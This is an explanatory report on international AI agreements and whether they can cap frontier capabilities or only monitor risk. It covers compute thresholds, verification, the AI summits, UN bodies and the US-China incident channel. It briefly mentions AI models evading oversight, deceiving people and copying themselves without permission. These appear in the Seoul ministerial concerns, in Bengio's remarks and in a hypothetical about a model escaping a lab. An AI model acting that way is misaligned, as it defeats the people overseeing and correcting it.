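# Whether international AI agreements can limit capabilities or only monitor them

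## What is the difference between monitoring AI and limiting it?

International agreements on artificial intelligence are declarations, promises and treaties in which governments, and sometimes companies, set out how they will develop and use advanced AI systems. Governments and companies have signed many of them since 2023 because they worry that more capable systems could make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, help attackers break into computer networks, or escape human control, and that one country's precautions do little good if developers elsewhere take none. Most of the agreements signed so far provide for exchanging information, testing systems and holding further talks, and few restrict what anyone may build.

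Risk monitoring means gathering and sharing information about AI systems and their dangers without restricting what developers may build. A capability limit forbids building AI systems above a stated level of ability, or of some measurable proxy for it. A government that accepts monitoring gives up some secrecy, while one that accepts a limit gives up systems it could otherwise have had, so it matters a great deal to that government whether its rivals do the same.

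### Frontier models and training compute

Agreements on advanced AI mostly concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that are among the most capable at the time. Sixteen companies made safety promises around a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Their text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA), covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The European Union's AI Act uses nearly the same words. This definition works well for deciding whose models to monitor, but it would fail as a limit on capabilities because the threshold would rise as models improved.

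Ability is also hard to regulate in advance, because nobody can test a model before it exists. Regulators have therefore turned to training compute. To train a model, a computer processes a large body of data and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process, however fast they are performed, and is usually given in FLOP (floating-point operations). In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations.

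The count matters because researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and the size of its errors, and models that make smaller errors tend to be more capable. Heim and Koessler note that a developer can calculate the count cheaply and estimate it before training starts. They add that an outside party, such as the firm renting out the chips, can confirm it without seeing proprietary details. The EU AI Act's *Recital 112* also relies on early estimates, since developers allocate compute at the planning stage and so know before training ends whether a model will cross a compute threshold (the amount of training compute above which a rule applies).

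Training compute is a crude measure of danger, because some models trained with a lot of it are harmless and some trained with little are not. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Developers can use compute after training too, by letting a model reason for longer or attempt a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier, though it remains useful as a first screen.

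Heim and Koessler wanted compute thresholds to do little more than pick out models for notification and testing. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) goes further and argues that a compute threshold should never decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. This objection is far stronger against a cap than against a reporting rule, because a badly placed cap forbids harmless work or allows dangerous work, while a badly placed reporting threshold creates needless paperwork or misses a model that should have been examined.

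### One training run under five kinds of rule

Suppose a company has booked tens of thousands of chips for four months to train its largest model yet. The kind of obligation in force determines what the company must do next and who could stop it.

Under an information-sharing agreement, the company or its government tells others that the run is planned, and perhaps later what the model can do. The United Nations Register of Conventional Arms, which dates from 1991, is a close counterpart in arms control. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, explains that the UN invites states to report each year how many tanks, warships, combat aircraft and other major weapons they have imported and exported. The register has no procedure for checking the figures. A similar AI register would give nobody the power to stop the run, and a company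 that didn't report it would face criticism at most.

A testing and reporting rule imposes duties on the company. Under the AI Act, it must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold, which may well be before training ends. It must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's 2025 law on frontier AI likewise covers companies that have "trained or initiated the training" of a high-compute model, and it provides for written governance frameworks and incident reports, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's guide *California's SB 53*. An authority can pursue a company that fails to report. But a reporting duty alone gives it no power to halt a training run because the results are alarming, though the European duty to reduce risks goes beyond reporting.

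A conditional limit lets a company start developing a model but requires it to stop development or hold back release if the model reaches a stated danger threshold and the safeguards are inadequate. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The companies set those thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judge whether a model has crossed one, so only the company conducting a training run could stop it.

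States could give that decision to someone else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) gives the example of a rule that every future frontier model must be tested for how much it would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. If the results indicated unmanageable risk, the developer would have to fix the problem and show in further tests that it had done so before releasing the model on a large scale. This restriction would apply at release. By then the model has been trained and is on the company's machines, where staff can use it and thieves can try to steal it.

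A use restriction governs what people may do with an AI system, whatever its ability. For example, it could ban letting AI authorise a nuclear launch. A company could still train as powerful a model as it liked, and governments would act only against a forbidden use. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 worked this way, since it prohibited the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons but left states free to make them. Bans on production and stockpiling came with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Even an absolute use restriction does not limit capabilities, so it falls outside the scale that ranks other measures by how much they restrain building.

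A fixed cap or ban determines whether a training run is lawful before it starts. The company compares its planned compute with the permitted amount, and if the plan exceeds it, the run is unlawful even if the model would have been harmless. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, is built around such caps, including one on further training of existing models. Its drafters would have preferred to limit training by the ability of the resulting system, but they used compute instead and also restricted research into better algorithms. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, explains that a drafter might want both because, under a compute cap alone, improvements in data and algorithms would continue to make models more capable.

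If the company went ahead anyway, its own government could stop it, provided it had passed the necessary law. Other governments would have a harder time. Finke distinguishes an ordinary treaty, where a violation might lead to sanctions or a referral to the UN Security Council, from an arrangement in which the signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" with a similar purpose, which would directly prevent training runs above a threshold. Finke's analysis assumes that states will not have such a device, in which case the main reason to comply is the damage a violation would do to a state's reputation.

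### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Verification means checking whether a party to an agreement is keeping a specific obligation. Arms controllers also use the word "monitoring" for part of this process. UNIDIR uses it for how inspectors obtain information, and uses "verification" for the whole process of gathering and analysing that information to judge compliance. Risk monitoring assesses the dangers of AI rather than compliance with an agreement. For example, a government laboratory monitors risk when it tests whether a model can help design a pathogen. Inspectors who examine a data centre to find out whether a state has exceeded a cap are verifying compliance. Most AI agreements provide for plenty of risk monitoring but no verification.

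A limit can hardly manage without verification. As Baker and colleagues observe, states may refuse to restrain their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. Their breakdown of the task gives an idea of its size. Inspectors would have to confirm that

- developers produced their declared models in the way they claim;
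- those models, and the data and code behind them, have the properties that the rule requires;
- known data centres have done no undeclared work;
- nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could be used for a violation.

Checking a model's properties is close to what safety testers already do with the models that developers present to them. Looking for hidden data centres is very different, because inspectors have to start from the possibility that a state is lying.

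Verification is also intrusive, because inspectors can see more than they need to check compliance. UNIDIR describes how negotiators have addressed this through "managed access", which lets hosts cover equipment with shrouds or switch off computers during a visit. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, inspectors X-rayed missile canisters with a machine set to show the type of missile but not the details of its design. In AI, the secrets are the models, data and code, which are most of what a leading developer has to protect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) finds that many of the ideal technical tools are not yet feasible, but that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for them. This makes verification more feasible, but it may be harder to agree on politically,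 because the inspected state must grant more access when the tools are weaker.

According to UNIDIR, a complete ban is almost always easier to verify than a ceiling, because any example of the forbidden item is a violation. This encouraged the negotiators of the 1987 treaty to eliminate intermediate-range missiles altogether instead of allowing a few. That solution isn't available for a compute cap, because the chips that could carry out a forbidden run also train permitted models and serve ordinary customers. Finding a data centre therefore doesn't prove a violation, and inspectors have to establish what it has been used for.

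Governments therefore cannot simply choose between monitoring AI and limiting it. Any credible limit needs its own monitoring system, usually a more demanding one than risk monitoring requires. A conditional limit also depends on risk monitoring, because only test results can show that a model has reached the threshold.

Detecting a violation is also different from enforcing an agreement, which means penalising the violator or ending the breach. The UN Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but any permanent member, including the United States and China, can veto a resolution.

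### Declarations, commitments and treaties

A rule's strictness is separate from its legal form. The Department of Justice Canada defines a declaration as generally a non-binding written instrument that sets out international principles and may carry political or moral force. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or a state that no court or treaty body can compel it to keep. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". A treaty's parties must perform it in good faith, and other states have no obligations under it unless they consent.

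Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, reports on draft conclusions from the International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law. Under these conclusions, whether an agreement is legally binding depends on what its participants intended. A clause declaring that a text is not legally binding will normally be enough to show that intention, although other provisions may contradict it. The title does not decide the question, so lawyers have to examine the substance of a "memorandum of understanding" like that of any other document.

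Treaties bind states, so an AI treaty would reach companies through national law. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires each member state to ban people and companies under its jurisdiction from doing what the treaty forbids, and to enforce the ban with criminal penalties. A cap on AI would need similar laws in every country with a developer able to exceed it.

A legally binding agreement can still lack any means of enforcement. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, distinguishes between whether an agreement is binding, how much change it demands, and whether it sets up any means of monitoring and punishing violations. The Geneva Protocol and the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 are both binding, but UNIDIR lists no dispute settlement or enforcement provisions for either. Koremenos (2016), in *The Continent of International Law*, found that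 about half of a random sample of agreements registered with the UN had no provisions for resolving disputes.

Monitoring can also come before limits. During the Cold War, European states, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a series of non-binding accords, the first of which, in 1975, provided for advance notice of large military manoeuvres. By 1986 the participants could demand inspections of one another's exercises, though no state had to accept more than three a year. According to UNIDIR, these accords laid the groundwork for the 1990 treaty that reduced conventional forces in Europe.

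Guzman (2003) regards treaty form, compulsory dispute resolution and monitoring as separate tools, each of which makes a violation more damaging to the state that commits it. If a treaty has no enforcement provisions, a serious breach can still entitle the other parties to suspend or end it under the Vienna Convention. That may be enough of a penalty when the treaty covers a trade concession, but under a cap on AI, it would leave a state free to start a forbidden training run because its rival had already carried one out.

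## What have governments agreed at the AI summits and the United Nations?

Governments have held four global summits on AI, at Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). Each produced at least one declaration. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel and an annual forum on AI, and China has founded an international organisation for AI cooperation. None of the resulting texts forbids anyone to build an AI system. Most provide for risk monitoring or general cooperation, although ministers in Seoul agreed one passage that contains part of a conditional limit.

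Nobody enforces summit declarations, so their verbs are the best guide to what governments have conceded. Governments promise more when they "resolve" to do something than when they "encourage" companies to do it, and they promise nothing when they "take note" of an initiative.

### The Bletchley Declaration

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published as host. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The signatories saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They added that the risks are hard to predict because nobody fully understands what these models can do.

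Their promises were much milder. The governments agreed to identify risks that concerned them all and build a shared scientific understanding of them. Each would also develop its own policies, which might include safety tests and more openness from developers. They would collaborate "as appropriate" and accepted that national approaches could differ. They encouraged developers to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing harmful capabilities, but did not require developers to do anything.

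All of this is risk monitoring, and it is fairly loose, since no government had to report anything to another. The signatories also assumed that progress would continue. They wanted to keep their understanding up to date "as capabilities continue to increase", and never raised the possibility of slowing that increase.

A smaller meeting at Bletchley Park dealt with testing. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries and the EU met ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and recognised the importance of bringing governments and developers together on the subject. China supported the broad declaration but was not part of this more practical discussion of who would examine the models.

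### Seoul and the search for thresholds

The same ten countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) on 21 May 2024. Their leaders supported the creation of national AI safety institutes and promised to encourage links between them. They also "noted" the commitments that AI companies made at the summit. These included the summit's strongest undertaking, a promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks could not be kept below a threshold. The leaders did not promise to hold the companies to it.

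Ministers from a larger group met the next day. Twenty-seven countries and the EU agreed on the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The countries included India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, but not China, which had attended the Bletchley Park summit.

This statement comes closer to a limit than anything else governments have agreed at the summits. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They also planned to define the capabilities that could create such a risk, and hoped to develop proposals before the Paris summit.

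The ministers already had two dangers in mind. A model might give meaningful help to terrorists or other non-state actors trying to make or use chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The ministers suggested that governments judging the risk might look not only at a model's abilities but also at its safeguards, its likely misuses and the number of people it reaches.

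To turn such a threshold into a conditional limit, governments would also have to decide who judges whether a model has crossed it and what happens then. The ministers recognised a growing role for governments in promoting "credible external evaluations", which could have supplied an independent judge, but they did not make them compulsory. They agreed nothing about what a developer would have to do once its model had crossed the threshold.

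The governments also defined the threshold by the risk a model would pose without mitigations, so a company whose model crossed it could add safeguards and continue. The limit would then depend on whether those safeguards were adequate, and the statement includes no test for that.

The ministers' description of their own responsibilities also leaves out models that a company uses only inside its own laboratories, even if they are more capable than anything on sale. The ministers recognised that they should establish frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models that are "commercially or publicly available".

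The ministers affirmed the importance of acting consistently with some binding international law, namely the conventions on chemical and biological weapons and Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state actors. These obligations existed before the summit. Like a use restriction, they can apply to what someone does with a model's help, but they do not limit the model's capabilities.

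### Paris and New Delhi

Despite the proposals on thresholds, the next summit's agreement set none for dangerous capabilities. The AI Action Summit in Paris issued this agreement, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), in February 2025. Its signatories promised to work towards open, inclusive and ethical AI that benefits employment and sustainable growth, according to Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*. The summit also launched an observatory, under the International Energy Agency, to study how much energy AI uses.

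HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counted 64 signatories to the statement, including China, the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. A British government spokesperson complained that the statement offered too little of practical use on global governance, although Agence Europe reported that Britain also cited the "national interest". The spokesperson's complaint doesn't show that Britain would have accepted a stricter statement.

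A note at the top of the Paris statement restricts it to civil uses of AI and describes this as the approach of the earlier summits too. If governments added a capability limit to such an agreement and kept this restriction, the limit would not cover military programmes, which are probably among rival states' greatest worries.

The declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026 received far more signatures, including those of both the United States and China. It has seven themes, including access to AI resources, scientific research, energy efficiency and skills (AI Impact Summit, 2026). Under every theme, the signatories take note of or recognise at least one voluntary initiative. For instance, they "take note" of a charter on spreading access to AI, which they describe as "voluntary and non-binding".

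The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "frontier". Its short passage on security recognises the importance of secure systems, voluntary industry measures and "appropriate policy frameworks", but does not name a danger these are meant to prevent. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration. Companies made separate pledges in New Delhi. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* reports that one concerned testing AI in more languages.

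News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the declaration by 21 February. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

| Text | Who agreed to it | What they undertook | Kind of obligation |
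|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | To study shared risks and develop national policies | Risk monitoring |
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU, without China | To support safety institutes and joint research | Risk monitoring |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the US but not China | To look for thresholds of severe risk | Risk monitoring, with the beginnings of a conditional limit |
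| Paris statement, February 2025 | 64 signatories, including China but not the US or UK | To work towards open, inclusive and ethical AI | General principles |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations by 24 February 2026, including the US and China | To cooperate, and to take note of voluntary initiatives | General principles |

The most widely endorsed summit text contains the least about danger, and China did not endorse the only one with a plan for thresholds. Broad membership may not have caused the weaker wording, because the hosts chose different themes and the American government changed between Seoul and Paris. However, the American and Chinese governments have endorsed the same summit text only when it contained nothing more demanding than calls for study and cooperation.

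### Safety institutes and the Hiroshima Process

Smaller groups have done some of the more practical work. In a statement of intent at the AI Seoul Summit (2024), the leaders of the ten countries and the EU commended the creation of AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that study advanced models and test them for dangerous abilities. The leaders also called for international coordination on the science of AI safety. Their ministers planned to share test data and good practice through the institutes and to work together on safety testing guidelines.

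If two institutes ask a model different questions about pathogens, one may judge it dangerous and the other may not, and their governments will have no common basis for a decision. Shared tests would help governments monitor risks now, and would be necessary for any conditional limit with the same threshold in every country.

South Korea promised its own AI safety institute, and the institutes planned to meet in San Francisco later in 2024, according to KEI, a Washington think tank on Korean affairs. At that meeting, in November, nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The founding members included Kenya but not China.

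The network has no authority over developers, and each institute depends on whatever access its own country's laws or companies provide. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models before release under agreements with individual companies. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the center made such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. These include most of the leading American developers, so the center can learn a good deal about their models. But even if all the network's members agreed that a model was dangerous, they could only advise their governments, and no summit text specifies what those governments should do with the advice.

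The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, began the Hiroshima Process in 2023 during Japan's presidency and drew up a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the code's reporting framework. Developers who choose to take part answer a common set of questions about how they assess and manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers.

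Like the UN's register of arms transfers, the framework makes participants' accounts easier to compare, but participants write those accounts themselves. It can show that a company has a procedure for evaluating dangerous capabilities, but an outsider would need access to the company's models or records to find out whether the procedure works. Companies can also choose not to take part.

Political interest in the Hiroshima Process may also be fading. The G7 countries updated the reporting framework in May 2026, around a meeting of their digital ministers. Their leaders met the following month at Évian in France, where they invited the heads of several AI companies to lunch and adopted nine declarations. Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima Process. Child safety was prominent in the texts, while the wider discussions of AI centred on supply chains,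 infrastructure and sharing information about incidents.

### The UN scientific panel

Almost every country is a member of the United Nations, which gives it a claim to speak for the world that no summit has. In August 2025, its General Assembly adopted the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. The resolution created two AI bodies and limited both to non-military AI.

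The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has 40 members, whom the UN General Assembly appoints for three years from a list recommended by the Secretary-General. They serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Their main task is to write an annual report that synthesises existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI.

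The resolution describes this report as "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The resolution gives the panel no right to test a model, enter a data centre or demand documents from a company or a government, so the panel cannot obtain an alarming test result that a developer keeps to itself. Its monitoring is therefore less direct than that of the safety institutes, since it depends on what they and other researchers have made available.

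The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The United Nations (2026) warned in its announcement that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said there was growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI. He added that scientists could not currently guarantee that increasingly capable systems would not cause catastrophic harm, either on their own or in the hands of malicious users.

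The report also describes a dilemma for governments, which need scientific evidence to make good AI policy but may miss their chance to prevent harm if they wait for that evidence to be conclusive. This could justify setting limits early, on incomplete evidence. It could equally justify better monitoring, which would make the evidence clear sooner. The panel recommended neither. According to Tanner and colleagues, its co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's role as a source of evidence.

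They had a good reason for caution, because if the panel endorsed a cap on training compute, governments that opposed one might begin to dispute its science as well. Somebody else would have to propose any danger threshold, but the panel's reports could still help a later negotiation, since countries are unlikely to agree on a threshold while they disagree about what models can do.

Another difficulty is that the panel issues full reports only once a year, while by its own account the amount of software work that AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, that amount would grow three- to eightfold between reports. The panel may publish shorter briefs in between, but those planned so far cover the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. Its first full report is due in time for a meeting in New York in May 2027, according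 to CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

That meeting will be the second session of the UN's other new body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly set it up so that governments, companies, researchers and campaigners can discuss cooperation and share good practice. It meets once a year for two days at most. Its listed topics include safe and trustworthy AI and human oversight, as well as help for developing countries and the development of open-source models, which developers publish for others to use and adapt.

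The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global system of AI governance and repeated his appeal for controls on autonomous weapons. Such controls would restrict how AI is used, and the Dialogue's mandate excludes military AI. The American representative, a White House adviser, emphasised adoption and economic growth, while the EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom.

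Under the resolution, the session's outcome was a summary by its two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. A co-chairs' summary records what its writers heard, and governments do not negotiate it line by line as they would a declaration. According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, an account by the UN's office for digital technologies, the co-chairs saw views converging in four areas:

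- AI could do much for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build the capacity to use it well.
- Large gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI.
- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is well placed to bring them together.

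These four areas do not include limits on capabilities, thresholds or verification. The written submissions that the organisers collected beforehand suggest a possible reason. Tanner and colleagues report that, among more than 1,500 submissions, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the other groups put safety first. A country with few data centres and no frontier developer may well see being left behind as a more immediate problem than a dangerous model. It could see a cap as another obstacle to catching up, even if the cap were set far above anything its own companies could train.

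The second session could produce something firmer. Its co-chairs are to hold consultations among governments and agree "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that first called for the panel and the Dialogue. In principle, governments could use the consultations to name dangerous capabilities as a priority and ask for negotiations on thresholds. Such an understanding would still not be a treaty, and the Dialogue would have no inspectors to check compliance.

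Its future is also uncertain. The Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, and will consider during the review whether the two bodies should continue. The resolution asks the Secretary-General to support them from existing resources and invites donors to contribute. This is modest support even for writing reports and holding meetings, and inspecting data centres around the world would need a different kind of institution.

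### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China launched its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, on 16 July 2026, ten days after the Geneva meeting began. China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed it in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will be based. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founding members. At least seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026).

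*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the agreement as a treaty. It therefore goes further in legal form than any of the summit declarations, and joins the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights as one of the few treaties in the field. However, the treaty sets up an organisation, whose stated aims are to promote cooperation and ensure that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. RCC, a body of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI.

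Common standards could help a future limit somewhat, because countries would need to measure models and computing power in the same way. Support for open-source AI could undermine a limit, because once a developer has published a model's parameters, anyone with enough computing power can copy the model and train it further, and no government can recall the copies. The members could combine a limit with support for open-source AI only if they kept models above the limit out of the open-source programme, and nothing in the published aims or functions suggests that they have considered this.

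The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 as a non-binding initiative to secure the supply of semiconductors, critical minerals and AI infrastructure. Like China's organisation, it was not set up to restrain what its members build. At the Pax Silica summit in Washington in June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in favour of what Tanner and colleagues call a pro-growth approach to AI. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica that month and China's organisation in July, so a country can belong to both.

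A limit would depend far more on the United States and China, which lead these two groups, than on how many other countries each group attracts. According to the UN panel's preliminary report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. A cap signed by every country except these two would cover only about 10% of that computing power.

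## What have the United States and China agreed?

American and Chinese leaders have agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, that their officials should discuss the risks and benefits of AI, and that the two countries should have a way to contact each other about AI incidents. The US Treasury Secretary has also reported a broader understanding about military decisions. None of these steps limits which AI systems either country may build.

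### Human control over nuclear weapons

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The White House and the Chinese government both included the point about nuclear weapons in their public summaries of the meeting.

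The United States gave up little by making the promise, because its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already committed it to keeping a human "in the loop". China probably gave up little too, since a leader has few reasons to want a machine to decide whether to start a nuclear war.

The agreement restricts only how AI is used, so both countries can still build models that help their nuclear forces analyse satellite images or detect incoming missiles. A president with ten minutes to respond to an AI system's warning would still make the decision, but might have no other evidence. The two leaders did not agree on any way to verify the promise, and inspectors could hardly do so without looking inside nuclear command systems, which are among a state's most closely guarded secrets.

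### How the incident channel came about

Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had discussed guardrails for AI, but The Next Web reported that no signed text followed. In July, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China was willing to implement the "important consensus" the two leaders had reached on AI. His remarks, reported in Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026), did not explain what the consensus was.

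The United States made the first concrete proposal. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in Manhattan and suggested that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Bessent presented this as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, which Stanciuc describes as the subject China has most consistently wanted to reopen.

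China did not say whether it accepted the idea until Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, less than a week later.

### The American and Chinese texts of September

The White House published its account of the visit late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts' passages on AI, which are nearly identical. In each, the two countries establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", announce its next session and agree to set up a bilateral communication channel for incidents.

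The texts differ slightly on the timing of the next exchange, which the White House expected "by November 2026" and China expected "in November 2026". The American text refers to the technology throughout as "Super Intelligence (SI)", Trump's preferred term for AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use this term. The Chinese text nevertheless uses "AI" throughout.

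The American administration's use of "superintelligence" to mean AI in general probably makes no difference to the dialogue, but it could cause trouble in a treaty. Researchers usually reserve the word for AI that outperforms humans at practically all cognitive tasks, and some of them want governments to ban it. If a treaty used the word in the administration's sense, such a ban would cover all AI.

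Exchanging views is also about the least two governments can promise. The United States and China did not agree to share test results or to tell each other about large training runs. Bessent was more ambitious in a speech on 10 November, where he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

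Such an exchange would help monitor risks, although sharing methods reveals much less than sharing results. A Chinese laboratory could adopt an American test for whether a model helps people make pathogens, run it on its own models and keep the findings to itself. Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. Neither Xinhua's accounts of that meeting nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mention an exchange of testing methods.

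### What the channel leaves undefined

Each government's published text has one sentence on the incident channel. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not explain what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it is unclear what kind of notification each side would give. Bessent's original proposal covered only national security events, but neither text includes that limit. In November he used the term "serious incidents", which is not much more precise.

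Suppose a Chinese company discovers during testing that one of its models has copied itself onto computers outside the laboratory. The model has harmed nobody, and the company thinks it has deleted every copy. China should report this at once if the channel is for accidents that might spread, but need not report it if the channel is only for events that have already damaged the other country. Reporting it would embarrass the company and reveal something about its most advanced work, so Chinese officials would have good reason to prefer the second reading. American officials would face the same temptation if the company were American.

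Stanciuc cites a report in Nikkei, a Japanese newspaper, that the American side intended to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents in the September talks. The United States could use the channel to complain about an attack that it blames on China, and China could deny responsibility. Governments can exchange such complaints without disclosing their own accidents, even though disclosures would tell the other side far more about the dangers of AI.

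The texts do not name an office to run the channel. The Treasury led the American side of the talks, but its officials would need technical help to judge whether a model had escaped. China's foreign ministry said in September that the countries had also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). An accident with a military AI system might belong in either channel. Developers would often be the first to know about an incident, but the September texts do not require them to inform their governments.

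Neither government has announced whether the other must reply, or how quickly. The Cold War "red telephone", to which some people have compared the channel according to Berkowitz, had more detailed terms than any announced for this one. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963, they specified its cable and radio circuits, and each promised to keep the link working continuously and deliver messages promptly to its leader. The treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents likewise lists the information that a state must provide. American and Chinese officials may be working out similar details in private, but on 10 November Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

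Even a well-designed channel would only be a way to monitor risks. An alert could help a government protect its own networks, but it could not stop the other country's work on the model.

Some observers value the September agreement mainly as a start. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that its emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability between the two countries more durable. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University is more doubtful, saying in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also see AI as valuable in global competition, which makes "aggressive action together" very difficult. Both may be right, since a channel for emergencies requires much less of two competitors than a limit on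 what they build.

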